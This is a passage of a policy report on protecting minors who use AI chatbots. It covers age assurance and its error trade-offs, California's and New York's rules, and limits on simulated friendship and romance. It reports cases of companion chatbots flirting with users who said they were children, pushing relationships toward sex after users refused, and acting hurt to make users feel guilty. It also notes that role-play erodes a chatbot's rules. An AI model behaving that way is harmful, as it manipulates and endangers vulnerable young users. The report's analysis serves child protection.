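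Flattery ranks low for this product because most homework conversations offer little opportunity for it. Nagata and colleagues cite experiments in which a single conversation with a flattering chatbot made people surer that they were right and less willing to accept blame in a dispute. Flattery should rank higher if the chat logs include students' questions about break-ups and family arguments. Delusions rank last because they are so rare, but they would rank near the top for a student with a history of psychosis.

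The company could help improve the evidence where it is weak. It might introduce limits on personal conversation in half of its schools, chosen at random, and in the rest a year later. All schools would have the same crisis response from the first day. With consent from students and parents, the company could ask an independent team to measure loneliness, friendships and grades in both groups. This would provide a year-long randomized comparison in minors, using a product they had chosen to confide in.

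## Finding out which users are minors

Teenage modes, bans on under-18s, limits on memory and alerts to parents protect a minor only if the operator recognises that the user is a minor. The methods for judging a user's age are known as age assurance, and they range from asking for a birthday to inspecting a passport.

Every method of identifying minors makes two kinds of error. It can classify a minor as an adult and give a 14-year-old the adult product. It can also classify an adult as a minor, in which case the adult loses features and may have to provide a photograph or an identity document to get them back. An error rate is hard to interpret unless it covers both.

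California's 2025 law on companion chatbots imposed special duties towards minors only when the operator knew that a user was a minor, so operators that never tried to find out had fewer duties. SB 1119, which the governor signed in September 2026, deletes those provisions and requires operators to deal with users' ages directly, according to the bill text published by the legislation tracker GovBuddy (*SB 1119*, 2026).

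### Asking the user or the phone

The simplest method is to ask users for their date of birth. ITIF describes self-reporting as minimally invasive but easy to falsify. Its error rate depends on what users gain by lying. A 15-year-old has more reason to lie when seeking romantic role-play than when seeking help with chemistry. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers opened accounts with stated ages from 13 to 19, and ChatGPT never asked them for proof of age.

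Adults have less reason than minors to lie about their age, and an adult who claims to be a minor only gets a more restricted chatbot. An operator can therefore believe users who say they are under 18, even if it doubts those who say they are adults.

California's Digital Age Assurance Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require companies that make operating systems, such as Apple and Google, to ask for the age of a device's main user during account setup. An adult account holder or the child's parent enters it. When someone downloads and opens an app, the developer requests a signal, and the operating system or app store returns one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. A chatbot's operator therefore receives the user's age range without seeing a birth certificate or the user's face. Under the September 2026 amendments, described in GovBuddy's *AB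 1856* (2026), developers may request only the minimum information they need and may not share the signal for unrelated purposes.

The system has not started, so nobody knows how often its signals will be wrong, but some ways to evade it are clear. The Act does not require anyone to check the age entered at setup, so a 15-year-old who sets up her own phone can claim to be 30. A family tablet sends the age of its main user, who may be a parent, and the Act does not hold companies liable when somebody else uses the device. A teenager who uses a chatbot only through a web browser may never trigger a signal, because the duty to request one arises when a user downloads and launches an app.

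The developer must normally treat the signal as the main evidence of age, unless it has "clear and convincing information" of its own that the signal is wrong. The Act's examples concern ages supplied by an account holder. The Act doesn't specify whether a user typing "I'm 13" into a chat would count as such information, which matters for chatbots because people tell them such things.

### Predicting age from behaviour

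In January 2026, OpenAI began predicting ChatGPT users' ages from their behaviour. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that uses how long an account has existed, when it is usually active, how its use changes over time and the user's stated age. The company's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a person talks about. If the model estimates that a user is under 18, OpenAI automatically moves the account to ChatGPT for Teens, a restricted version launched in August (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*). OpenAI says it chooses the safer version when it is unsure.

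Estimating users' ages from their habits and conversations requires no documents and can work even if a user gives a false birth date. However, the operator must analyse this information to infer something users may not have wanted to reveal. The method probably also works poorly on new accounts, which have little history to analyse.

OpenAI's system for identifying minors at times misclassified about 12% of them as adults, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The same report put the number of minors using ChatGPT at about 100 million a week, so a 12% error rate would leave some 12 million in the adult version. OpenAI replied that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic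 audio, images or video*. The Decoder doesn't give the rate at which the system misclassified adults as minors, so readers can tell little from the 12% about how good the classifier is.

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested the system in August and September 2026, using several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Testers posing as young adolescents sent about 1,000 different prompts in more than 160 new chats over seven days, during and after school hours. They mentioned puberty, locker combinations, middle-school homework and needing a parent's permission, and some said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT sometimes repeated the correct age in its replies, but none of the accounts moved into the teenage version.

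A week may be too short to test a system that relies partly on long-term patterns, and several accounts are too few to estimate a national error rate. The test still shows a serious weakness, because a 13-year-old could have many risky conversations in a week. A parent who saw ChatGPT mention the child's age might also wrongly assume that the teenage protections were on. The institute asked OpenAI which accounts it applies age prediction to, how quickly the protections should start and how families can tell whether they are on.

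Other large operators use age prediction too. In October 2025, when Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chats for minors, it said it would combine its own age model with outside tools, including those of the identity-checking company Persona. Google began testing age estimation on American accounts in 2025, using signals such as searches and the types of YouTube videos people watch. Adults it mistakes for minors can correct the error with an identity document or a selfie. Meta looks for teenagers who have given Instagram an adult birth date, and ITIF reports that Meta bars teenagers from its AI characters unless a parent approves.

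Meta has also blocked more than 750,000 accounts in Australia as belonging to under-16s, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. The number shows how many people an age system can affect, but it doesn't measure accuracy because it leaves out the children Meta missed and doesn't separate out any blocked users who were 16 or over.

### Faces and identity documents

Facial estimation software estimates a person's age from a selfie without needing to identify them, using patterns learned from photographs of people whose ages were known. ITIF considers it better for privacy than an identity check, and notes that its accuracy varies with image quality, age, gender and region of birth. ITIF cites a "positive rate" of 99.3% for 13- to 17-year-olds from Yoti, a large provider of the technology.

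ITIF does not give the age threshold behind that seemingly near-perfect figure. Software that flags everyone who looks under 25 will catch nearly every 17-year-old, but it will also flag many 20-year-olds. The same software would be much worse at separating 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds, because their faces hardly differ. An operator can allow for this by accepting a selfie only from people who look well over 18 and asking everyone else for another form of proof.

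For a document check, the user uploads a passport or driving licence. The software reads the date of birth and compares the photograph with a live selfie, which makes it harder to use a stolen licence. The check does little to stop a minor whose older brother agrees to complete it for them. ITIF rates identity checks as more accurate than self-reporting but more invasive, and notes that not all adults have a government document.

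OpenAI uses these checks mainly to let adults appeal being moved into the teenage version of ChatGPT. Those adults keep their accounts but lose access to some content, including sexual, romantic or violent role-play. OpenAI emails them and prompts them to verify their age, and Persona then asks for a live selfie, a government document or, in some countries, both. According to OpenAI, Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate. Once Persona confirms that a user is an adult, OpenAI removes the restrictions and stops predicting their age.

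TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* (2026) reports that many adults misclassified as minors are bothered less by the extra click than by having to give up more personal details to correct the company's mistake.

### What the threshold does

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, 10% of whom are minors, and a classifier that identifies both minors and adults correctly 90% of the time. It flags 90,000 of the 100,000 minors and misses 10,000. It also wrongly flags 90,000 of the 900,000 adults. Half of the 180,000 users it flags are therefore adults, even though it is 90% accurate, because adults outnumber minors nine to one.

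A classifier of this kind gives each user a score, and the operator decides how high the score must be before the account changes. The table shows the effect of moving that threshold. The figures in the top and bottom rows are rounded and calculated as if each group's scores formed a bell curve of the same width.

| Threshold | Minors found | Minors missed | Adults flagged by mistake | Adults among those flagged |
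|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: flags on slight suspicion | 97,000 | 3,000 | 225,000 | 70% |
| Middle | 90,000 | 10,000 | 90,000 | 50% |
| High: flags only when fairly sure | 70,000 | 30,000 | 18,000 | 20% |

Moving from the high threshold to the middle one protects 20,000 more minors and inconveniences 72,000 more adults, or between three and four adults for each extra minor. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one protects another 7,000 minors and inconveniences another 135,000 adults, or about 19 for each extra minor. That ratio might be acceptable if flagged adults lose only romantic role-play until they confirm their age with a selfie. It would be much harder to justify if the operator locked flagged users out.

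The share of users who are minors matters as much as the classifier. On a social app for teenagers with a million users, 90% of them minors, the same 90% classifier would flag only 10,000 adults, about 1% of everyone it flagged. But it would miss 90,000 minors, so the operator would do better to assume that everyone is a minor.

### Protecting everyone until they are shown to be adults

With this approach, the operator gives every account the minor's protections and lifts them only when it has good evidence that the user is an adult. A teenager could no longer escape the safeguards just because the classifier missed her. She would have to pass as an adult, which is harder if the operator doesn't accept a typed birth date. The Youth AI Safety Institute recommends that OpenAI take this approach with ChatGPT and treat anyone it has not verified as an adult as underage.

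Starting every user on the restricted product inconveniences adults. A company that supplies a homework chatbot only to students aged 13 to 17, like the one with 20,000 students in the earlier example, has no adult users to inconvenience and no reason to check ages. But if a companion app sells romance to adults, nearly all of them would want to prove their age, so the company or its contractor would collect more face images and documents than if it checked only doubtful accounts.

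California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act had already offered businesses a similar choice. It requires online services that children are likely to use to either estimate users' ages with reasonable certainty or give everyone the privacy protections meant for children, according to the summary of existing law in GovBuddy's *AB 1043* (2025).

#### California and New York

Section 21811 of SB 1119 applies that choice to companion chatbots. An operator can determine each user's age through the Digital Age Assurance Act and, if that fails, rely on an age determination under another state law. It can instead give every user the child protections, most of which apply from July 2027. An operator that bans minors must still comply with this section and publish a description of how it does so.

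Operators that apply the child protections to every user may still need to check some users' ages. The child settings turn off persistent memory and limit use to two hours a day, and the operator may not change them unless it has "actual knowledge" that the user is not a child. Under the Digital Age Assurance Act, a developer that receives an age signal counts as having actual knowledge of the user's age range, so a phone registered to an adult would probably be enough. As written, the exception covers only these default settings, so other protections, such as the ban on simulating romantic interest, would seem to apply to adults too. That makes protecting every user this way unattractive to a company that sells simulated romance.

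New York's bill, in the version printed as New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), makes the protected version the default. An operator may not provide features that the bill lists as unsafe for minors, such as claims to have human emotions, unless it has used a permitted method to determine that the user is not a minor. The bill does not require an operator to check ages if it leaves those features out for everyone.

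Until state rules on age assurance are in force, the bill sets its own conditions. An operator may accept a user's own statement about age only if the user claims to be a minor. It must offer more than one method of checking, and at least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator. For example, the operator could offer a selfie check, or have an outside company examine the user's passport and report only that the user is over 18. The method must also reasonably guard against evasion and keep little data.

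Suppose a 16-year-old sets up her own phone with a false birth date and opens a companion app. In California, the phone signals that she is an adult, and an operator that accepts the signal in good faith is not liable for the error unless it has clear evidence that she is a minor. Under New York's bill, the operator would need more than her own claim to be an adult, such as a facial age estimate. New York's approach is harder to evade but requires more adults to submit to a check. To limit the privacy risk, the bill would require operators to use the information only to determine age and delete it immediately after the attempt, with an exception for legal duties. Persona's seven-day retention limit for ChatGPT would apparently be too long.

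### Objections from EFF and ITIF

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, opposes age checks in general. In its May 2026 letter, *A.B. 1856*, EFF objected to extending California's device signals before the original law had taken effect. It argued that the system harms the privacy and free speech of all internet users and especially burdens open-source software developers. The version of the bill at that time went further than the final law, and EFF warned that it would make every web browser and website request and collect users' ages.

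Legislators removed the browser and website requirement and kept an exemption for open-source developers. EFF withdrew its opposition in July in a letter, *A.B. 1856* (Alajaji, 2026), but still considers the underlying law a threat to privacy and security and doubts that it is constitutional. Alajaji wrote that "no one should have to provide or verify their age to access the internet."

ITIF mainly objects that excluding minors requires a service to check its adult users too, and that adults who lack documents or want to remain anonymous lose access to lawful speech. It expects this to raise problems under the US First Amendment, which protects free speech. ITIF also doubts that legislators can define which chatbots need an age check, and asks whether a conversation about sexual orientation would count as a "sexual conversation".

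Supporters of age assurance reply that a tick-box is no longer enough, given what chatbots may offer adults. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* made this case after OpenAI said it would allow erotica for verified adults, a plan the company postponed indefinitely in March 2026. The centre wants effective checks that work for very large numbers of users, whether through traditional verification or age prediction.

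Device signals address part of the privacy objection, because the user gives an age once instead of sending documents to every app. Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety*, a law firm's guide, presents them as an alternative to checks by individual sites and cites a data breach at the chat service Discord as an example of the security risk. EFF still objects to users having to state an age at all.

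The speech objection is strongest against outright bans, because an adult who fails or refuses the age check can't use the chatbot at all. It is weaker when that adult can still use a chatbot that answers questions but doesn't simulate romance. Even then, the state would be restricting what adults can read and write until they prove their age, and American courts may not accept that.

ITIF proposes an optional "child flag". Congress would require operating systems to let parents mark a device as a child's, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the mark and block that content. Adults would not have to reveal anything, and chatbots would not need to collect any more personal information. The proposal would work well for families who use it, but every app would treat a child whose parents never set the flag as an adult. Many young people told Common Sense Media that no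 parent had discussed AI safety with them, so the flag could miss a large number of children, possibly including those with the least supervision at home.

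## Limiting simulated friendship, romance and authority

An operator that treats a user as a minor has to decide how much like a person the chatbot may act. The weakest limit is a single notice that the user is talking to AI. Operators can go further and repeat the notice, stop the chatbot from claiming to be human or to have feelings, prohibit romance and sexual role-play, or prohibit any claim of a relationship with the user. The strongest limit is to block minors from open-ended companion chat. Stricter limits also take away more of what some teenagers say helps them.

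### Notices and reminders

A notice is the easiest limit to build because it is part of the interface and doesn't depend on the model. The operator puts a line such as "This is an AI, not a person" at the top of the chat, and a timer can show it again later. Character.AI used a timer to address a different concern, screen time addiction, before it closed its chats to minors. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* describes a reminder that every user got after an hour of conversation. From July 2027, California's SB 1119 will require a notice in language suited to children, "reinforced periodically during extended interactions" at an interval the operator chooses.

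A notice that a chatbot is an AI doesn't change what the chatbot writes. If a character called Ethan tells a 13-year-old that he lay awake thinking about her, his message contradicts the notice and is more interesting to her. Users also stop noticing a label they have seen many times.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo dispute the assumption, behind laws that require reminders, that people become less attached to a chatbot when they remember it is a machine. Their opinion paper, summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, cites several studies in which people in relationships with chatbots became attached even though they knew they were talking to a machine. People may even confide more in a chatbot because it can't judge them or gossip about them, and confiding tends to deepen attachment. The researchers also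 warn that a reminder could make an isolated person feel more alone and, in the most extreme cases, contribute to suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the companion in its own world.

Their paper draws on related research and doesn't report a trial of reminders. One small experiment, described in PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, suggests that labels can reduce disclosure. In it, 22 adults talked to two chatbots that used the same language and disclosed more to the one researchers had introduced as human. This is weak evidence about how labels affect teenagers who have already talked with the same character many times.

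Other researchers disagree about whether reminders are worth having. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) suggests that reminders inside the chat could help with compulsive use. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) finds it unclear how effective California's notices will be. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) suggests that letting users form their own view of the chatbot might serve some of them better than repeated interruptions, especially those who get meaningful support from it. There appear to be no trials measuring how repeated reminders affect minors.

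Notices are still useful because a child who thinks a real person is typing needs to know it is a chatbot. A cautious operator would show a plain notice at the start, have the chatbot answer honestly whenever a user asks what it is, and avoid interrupting a conversation about loneliness with a stock reminder. California's text has no exception for a distressed child, but it sets no fixed interval, so the operator has some freedom over timing and wording.

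### Claims of humanity and feeling

Developers can also limit what the chatbot says by training the model to avoid sentences such as "I missed you". Operators can forbid such sentences in the standing instructions and use an output filter to catch any that get through.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a more precise method. The researchers trained a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to the internal activity of the open model Llama-3.1-70B while it wrote. Adding the vector made the replies warmer and more relationship-seeking, and subtracting it made them colder and more formal. They built five versions across this range, and in a check with 297 people, relationship-seeking behaviour increased steadily from the coldest version to the warmest while the replies remained coherent. A developer could use the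 same method to make a model less relationship-seeking for minors, but an operator that rents a model usually can't access its internal activity.

Role-play is the most common way around a ban on chatbots claiming to have feelings. If a user asks the chatbot to pretend to be her older brother, a model that would never claim to love her may write the brother's love as part of the story. User-made characters make this harder to control, and Character.AI had more than 10 million of them, according to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026). A creator's description works like a second set of standing instructions. If it includes "Ethan is secretly in love with you", the model has to reconcile that with the operator's rule.

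Long conversations weaken the rule further. The model generates each reply from the operator's instructions and the conversation so far, so after three hundred affectionate messages the instructions are only a small part of its input. Repeating them at intervals or starting a new conversation can help.

Claims of feeling are hard to filter because some are ordinary politeness, such as "I'm glad that helped", which few people would take literally. A filter strict enough to block that phrase would make the chatbot sound stilted, while a looser one might also let through "I'm so glad I have you".

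A chatbot's claim to have feelings is more serious when it puts pressure on the user. In the Reddit posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied, one user described a character that acted upset when told the user would be away for a while. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing that the chatbot wasn't real. That teenager would have learned nothing new from a notice, but would have had much less cause for guilt if the chatbot had never acted hurt.

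### An experiment on conversational style

*I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) tested how young adolescents react to a chatbot that talks like a friend. The study recruited 284 parent-child pairs in the United States through an online research platform. The children were 11 to 15 years old, with an average age of 13, and 58% had used a companion app.

Each participant read two short conversations, in random order, about a student whose classmates had ignored their ideas for a group project. The researchers had generated both with GPT-4.5 and matched them for length. In the relational version, the chatbot spoke in the first person, said it cared, told the student "I'm proud you're thinking about trying again" and promised to support them. In the transparent version, it mentioned that AI doesn't have feelings and talked about what many students go through. Both versions encouraged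 the student to talk to the group.

The adolescents rated each chatbot on five scales from 1 to 5.

| Average rating by adolescents | Relational | Transparent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 |
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.61 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 |

The researchers then asked adolescents which chatbot they would prefer for themselves, and parents which they would prefer for their child. Among the 253 adolescents who gave a clear preference, 66.8% chose the relational version, 13.8% chose the transparent one and 19.4% liked both equally. Another 27 didn't want to chat with either. Parents were more cautious, but 53.4% of those with a clear preference chose the relational version and 28.8% chose the transparent one.

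The adolescents probably found the transparent chatbot somewhat less helpful, although they still rated it well, so dropping a chatbot's claims of feeling may make it seem less helpful. Kim and colleagues conclude that the two styles seemed similarly helpful, because the difference was not statistically significant in their adjusted model (p = 0.082). But in their table, the gap in helpfulness is larger than the gap in trust, which they count as a real difference. With about 280 adolescents and the spread of ratings in the paper, a plain comparison of the two averages would put the helpfulness gap of 0.41 well beyond chance.

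Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot had weaker relationships and more distress. Their parents rated their family relationships at 46.6, on a scale with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, compared with 51.9 for those who preferred the transparent version. The adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot also scored higher on anxiety (51.3 against 44.9) and stress (55.8 against 51.6). Their relationships with other children were worse than those of adolescents who liked both versions equally. Depressive symptoms did not differ clearly. Only about 35 adolescents preferred the transparent version, so comparisons with that group are imprecise.

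The experiment shows what appeals to adolescents on first reading, but participants did not talk to a chatbot, and the results don't show how months of use would affect them. The two versions also differed in several ways, including praise, promises, use of the first person and the statement about lacking feelings. A designer would want to know how adolescents respond to a third style that is warm and attentive but makes no claim to care. Kim and colleagues recommend testing narrower elements separately, which would help answer that question.

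### Romance, relationships and companion chat

A ban on romance and sexual role-play combines a rule for the model with filters on the user's messages and the model's replies. The teenage version of ChatGPT has stronger protections in this area, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'* (2026).

Explicit sexual content is fairly easy for a filter to recognise. Romance is harder, because "I saved you a seat" means something different after a week of flirting. The filter therefore has to score the whole conversation. Limits on romance must also work for characters that users create. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found a Character.AI chatbot modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that had held more than 3,000 conversations. It continued to flirt with a reporter after she claimed to be a child, as Nolan (2025) reports in *Character.AI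 bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. The company later removed the chatbot.

Sometimes the chatbot starts the romance. Namvarpour and colleagues describe a user who set up a character as a parent figure, but the chatbot kept turning the relationship sexual. Other users said it carried on after they told it to stop or said they were underage. This failure is particularly bad in a product that teenagers use to learn what to expect from a partner. An operator could use software to end the scene when a user refuses or says they are underage, so that stopping doesn't depend on the model's compliance.

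A ban on chatbots claiming any relationship with the user is hard to enforce, because a chatbot can imply a friendship without mentioning one. A fixed name, a familiar tone and a question about yesterday's maths test may be enough. Such details are hard to filter, and the ban works better when the operator also restricts what the chatbot remembers from earlier conversations.

Two Harvard scholars, including the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, propose in *Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that minors choose a chatbot's role at the start of each conversation and that the role then be locked. A tutor, for example, would have to correct mistakes and set some difficult work. Operators could disable the companion role below a certain age. They argue that today's chatbots can drift from calculus help to friendship to therapy without anyone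 deciding on the change. Locking the role would make that drift easier to detect, since a tutor that writes "I'll always be here for you" is plainly out of role. However, the lock works only if the model stays in its role, and a lonely student can still confide in a tutor.

The strongest limit, and the simplest to build, is for the operator to remove the text box that lets minors talk freely to characters and leave only fixed activities, such as stories with a few choices. Minors cannot restore the box with a clever prompt. The limit fails when a minor passes as an adult, switches to an app with weaker safeguards or has the same conversation with a general-purpose chatbot.

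### What California and New York prohibit

California's and New York's laws set different limits. New York's governor signed the state's law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, six months before California's comparable rules, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The table compares the California text that GovBuddy published with print B of the New York bill from the New York State Senate.

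| Behaviour towards a minor | California, SB 1119 | New York, S. 9051-B |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be human or to have feelings | Bars claims to be "sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human" | Bars output suggesting that the chatbot is a real or fictional character that is human, alive or has human emotions |
| Romance | Bars "expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child" | No separate item; the bans on human emotions and personal relationships would cover most of it |
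| Other relationships | Bars claims to understand the child because of "a special or unique relationship" | Bars stating or implying a personal or professional relationship, or the role of an authority figure |
| Opinions | No general ban | Bars output framed as the chatbot's "personal opinions or emotional appeals", even if the user asks for it |
| Emotional support | Bars encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for it | Bars unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct response |

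Both laws also prohibit sexual material and flattery, and both prohibit encouraging a child to hide things from adults, though in different words.

California requires "reasonable measures to prevent" the listed behaviour. An operator that trains the model, filters its output and fixes the failures it finds could comply even if the chatbot occasionally behaves that way. New York makes it unlawful to provide a feature that generates the listed output "at any point" during an interaction, so a single such reply might be a violation.

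New York's law also covers more products, because it applies to any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in natural language, including ChatGPT as well as Character.AI. The law exempts tools that provide only research or technical assistance, but only if they cannot respond on other topics. The homework company with 20,000 students would probably not qualify, because its chatbot answers students who confide in it.

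Some items on New York's list would affect ordinary teaching. A chatbot that introduces itself as "your tutor" may be claiming a professional relationship. If a student asks whether her essay is good, "I think the second paragraph is weak" looks like a personal opinion, while "the second paragraph gives no evidence for its claim" does not. Operators can train a model to give the second kind of reply, which may also teach the student more.

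Role-play is harder to make compliant by rewording. A chatbot that answers a class's questions as Macbeth, or plays a Paris waiter to help a student practise French, suggests that it is a human character. Read literally, New York's text forbids both. It would still allow the chatbot to write a scene about Macbeth, because the chatbot would then be the narrator. California's text is more permissive about the waiter, but it has no express exception for fiction, and a chatbot playing Juliet opposite a 14-year-old playing Romeo could breach the ban on romantic interest.

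### A worked example: "you're the only one who gets me"

Suppose a 14-year-old writes "you're the only one who gets me" to a general-purpose chatbot, and both laws are in force and cover the chatbot. The table contains judgements of three possible replies. The first column of judgements is based on the APA panel's advice to protect real friendships, remind users that they are talking to a bot and point them towards other people.

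| Reply | APA's advice | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A.** "I get you because what we have is special. I care about you, and you can always come to me." | Fails. It strengthens the belief that only the chatbot understands her | Fails on special understanding, claimed emotion and encouraging reliance | Fails on human emotions, a personal relationship and an emotional appeal |
| **B.** "I am an AI. I do not have feelings and cannot understand you. Please speak to a trusted adult." | Partly follows it. The reminder and the suggestion are there, but she may stop talking before anyone learns what is wrong | Passes | Passes |
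| **C.** "Feeling that nobody else gets you can be lonely. I'm a computer program, so I can't replace someone who knows you. What happened today? I can help you work out how to tell a friend or someone at home." | Follows it most closely | Probably passes | Probably passes, with some doubt about the remark on loneliness |

Reply A is similar to the relational chatbot that most adolescents in Kim's experiment preferred. That chatbot told the student "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime", a statement that would be hard to defend under either law.

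Reply B is the safest legally, so a nervous operator might choose it, although neither law requires a reply this cold. It is also the kind of reminder that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo warn about, and the girl receiving it has just said that nobody else understands her.

Reply C acknowledges the girl's feeling without claiming to share it. Its compliance in New York is uncertain because of the rule on emotional content. She raised the subject herself, so a remark about loneliness is probably a direct response, but a strict reader could object that she never mentioned being lonely. Asking about her day is useful because a message like hers can be an early sign of a crisis, and the chatbot needs more information to respond well.

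Small changes in wording can make Reply C fall under a restriction. "It breaks my heart to hear that" would be a claim of emotion in both states. "I think your friends are being unfair" would be a personal opinion in New York, while California has no general rule against such opinions. An operator serving both states would have to meet the stricter rule on each point or change the chatbot's behaviour by location.

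### Objections to stricter limits

Critics of New York's law say that companies can't tell where warmth becomes companionship. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, told the Associated Press that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined. In the report, published by ABC News, she asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The cases of the essay and the Paris waiter support her point. New York's attorney general can issue rules that clarify the categories and ban further features that simulate companionship. Until the categories are clarified, operators have a reason to give every sad teenager Reply B, because they face penalties for each violation.

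Vagueness is a weaker objection to the narrower bans. Operators know what it means for a chatbot to say it is human or to tell a child it is in love with them, and outsiders can test for both. ITIF opposes blanket bans but supports targeted safeguards against documented harms, and these two bans seem to fit that description.

Strict limits also take a creative outlet away from some teenagers. In the accounts that Namvarpour and colleagues collected, one user approached painful experiences through fictional scenes because the distance made them easier to handle. Another tried out different pronouns with a chatbot before using them with people. A third practised romantic conversations and then found the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. Other accounts from the same researchers are more troubling. One user couldn't always tell whether a remembered event had happened in life or in a chat,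 and others felt their personalities drifting towards those of the characters they played.

A story mode could keep part of the benefit. The teenager would direct the characters, and the chatbot would narrate in the third person without speaking to her as one of them. This would suit fictional scenes better than rehearsing a difficult conversation, where she needs someone to answer back. For rehearsal, an operator might allow scenes that end after a few minutes and don't carry over to the next day, though there is no exception for them in New York's text.

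The most difficult objection to banning chatbots from talking like friends is that a ban would take most from isolated teenagers, who have the least support elsewhere. Kim's experiment suggests that adolescents with weaker relationships and more anxiety are especially drawn to this style. They may also be the most likely to become dependent on it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, but no trial has yet compared them.

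This objection is much stronger against removing the chatbot than against limiting what it may claim. If an operator removes the chat, a lonely 14-year-old can no longer describe her day at midnight and get a sensible, kind reply. Under the narrower limits, she still gets that reply, but the program can't falsely assure her that it loves her.

Advocates of a full ban answer that milder rules would not work on a product built to create dependence. In Issues in Science and Technology, the founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy calls for a federal ban on emotionally immersive companions for minors, arguing that anything less is unlikely to neutralise the risk reliably. The failures in role-play and long conversations support the claim that softer limits are unreliable, but a ban is not fully effective either, as Character.AI found.

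### Character.AI's withdrawal of open-ended chat

Character.AI had already tried several milder limits, including a ban on romance with teenagers and the one-hour reminder, before it announced the ban on open-ended chat for minors on 29 October 2025. In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), the company said one reason was the question of how such chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". A leading companion company thus acknowledged that the relationship itself might be a problem, not only sexual or violent content. About 10% of its 20 million users were minors, so the change affected roughly two million young people.

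The company phased the chats out in less than four weeks, first limiting minors to two hours a day and then lowering the limit. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports that the company also consulted specialists in teenage online safety and gave users lists of other forums and mental health resources.

Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, supported the ban but told KQED that a sudden separation might make some children feel as if a best friend or boyfriend had just died, and that researchers had linked some suicidal behaviour to abrupt loss. She asked California's public health department to warn parents. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which wants minors kept off AI companions, thought the time limits were better than stopping overnight but called for slower weaning. He also wanted the company to connect distressed children with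 clinicians and teach parents to recognise dependence.

Some of what users wrote supports their concern. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) found emotional attachment in about a fifth of the Character.AI users' posts it analysed, and intense grief when a character was deleted or became inaccessible. One user in Namvarpour's study described having a panic attack on waking to find a chatbot site down. Another said an app had helped with their mental health until an age restriction shut them out.

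After the announcement, Futurism found self-described minors on the company's Reddit forum who were sad or angry, and some who blamed other teenagers for misusing the characters. Reddit posts can't show how two million people fared. To find out, researchers would have needed to measure loneliness, sleep and friendships before the limits began and again some months later, ideally alongside similar teenagers who used other apps. Without such a study, the withdrawal doesn't show whether removing a companion helps or harms the average teenager.

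ParentsTogether, an American parents' group, reported afterwards that the company had introduced age verification for existing children's accounts but not for new adult ones, so a child could open a new account and claim to be an adult. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* also notes anecdotal evidence that young people were still getting in, but nobody has published a count.

eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, lists videos, stories and streams made with characters as the features still open to minors who follow the rules. The stories use a choose-your-own-adventure format, which removes the endless private conversation, but ParentsTogether found some in which cartoon characters acted out disturbing scenes.

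Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families suing the company, called the ban a "good first step" in a statement to Nolan. She objected that the company had kept the design features that create dependence, for adults as well as children. A user who turned 18 the day after the ban could return to the same characters, which would behave as they had before.

Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026 after lawsuits over the deaths of minors and a struggle to earn revenue (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). A companion can therefore disappear because its operator runs out of money, and there may be no staff to withdraw it gradually. Research reviewed by Namvarpour and colleagues recommends planning for the end of a service with advance notice, help with the transition and a way for users to keep their conversation histories.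 For minors, an operator could prepare the notice to parents and referrals to human support before launch, and set aside the money to pay for them.

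## Setting defaults for privacy and memory

Even a chatbot that never claims to be a friend can store months of a teenager's confidences, and its default settings largely determine what the operator does with them. In a 2002 experiment, Eric Johnson, Steven Bellman and Gerald Lohse asked internet users whether they wanted to hear about more health surveys. 48% accepted when they had to tick a box to accept, compared with 96% when they had to tick a box to refuse.

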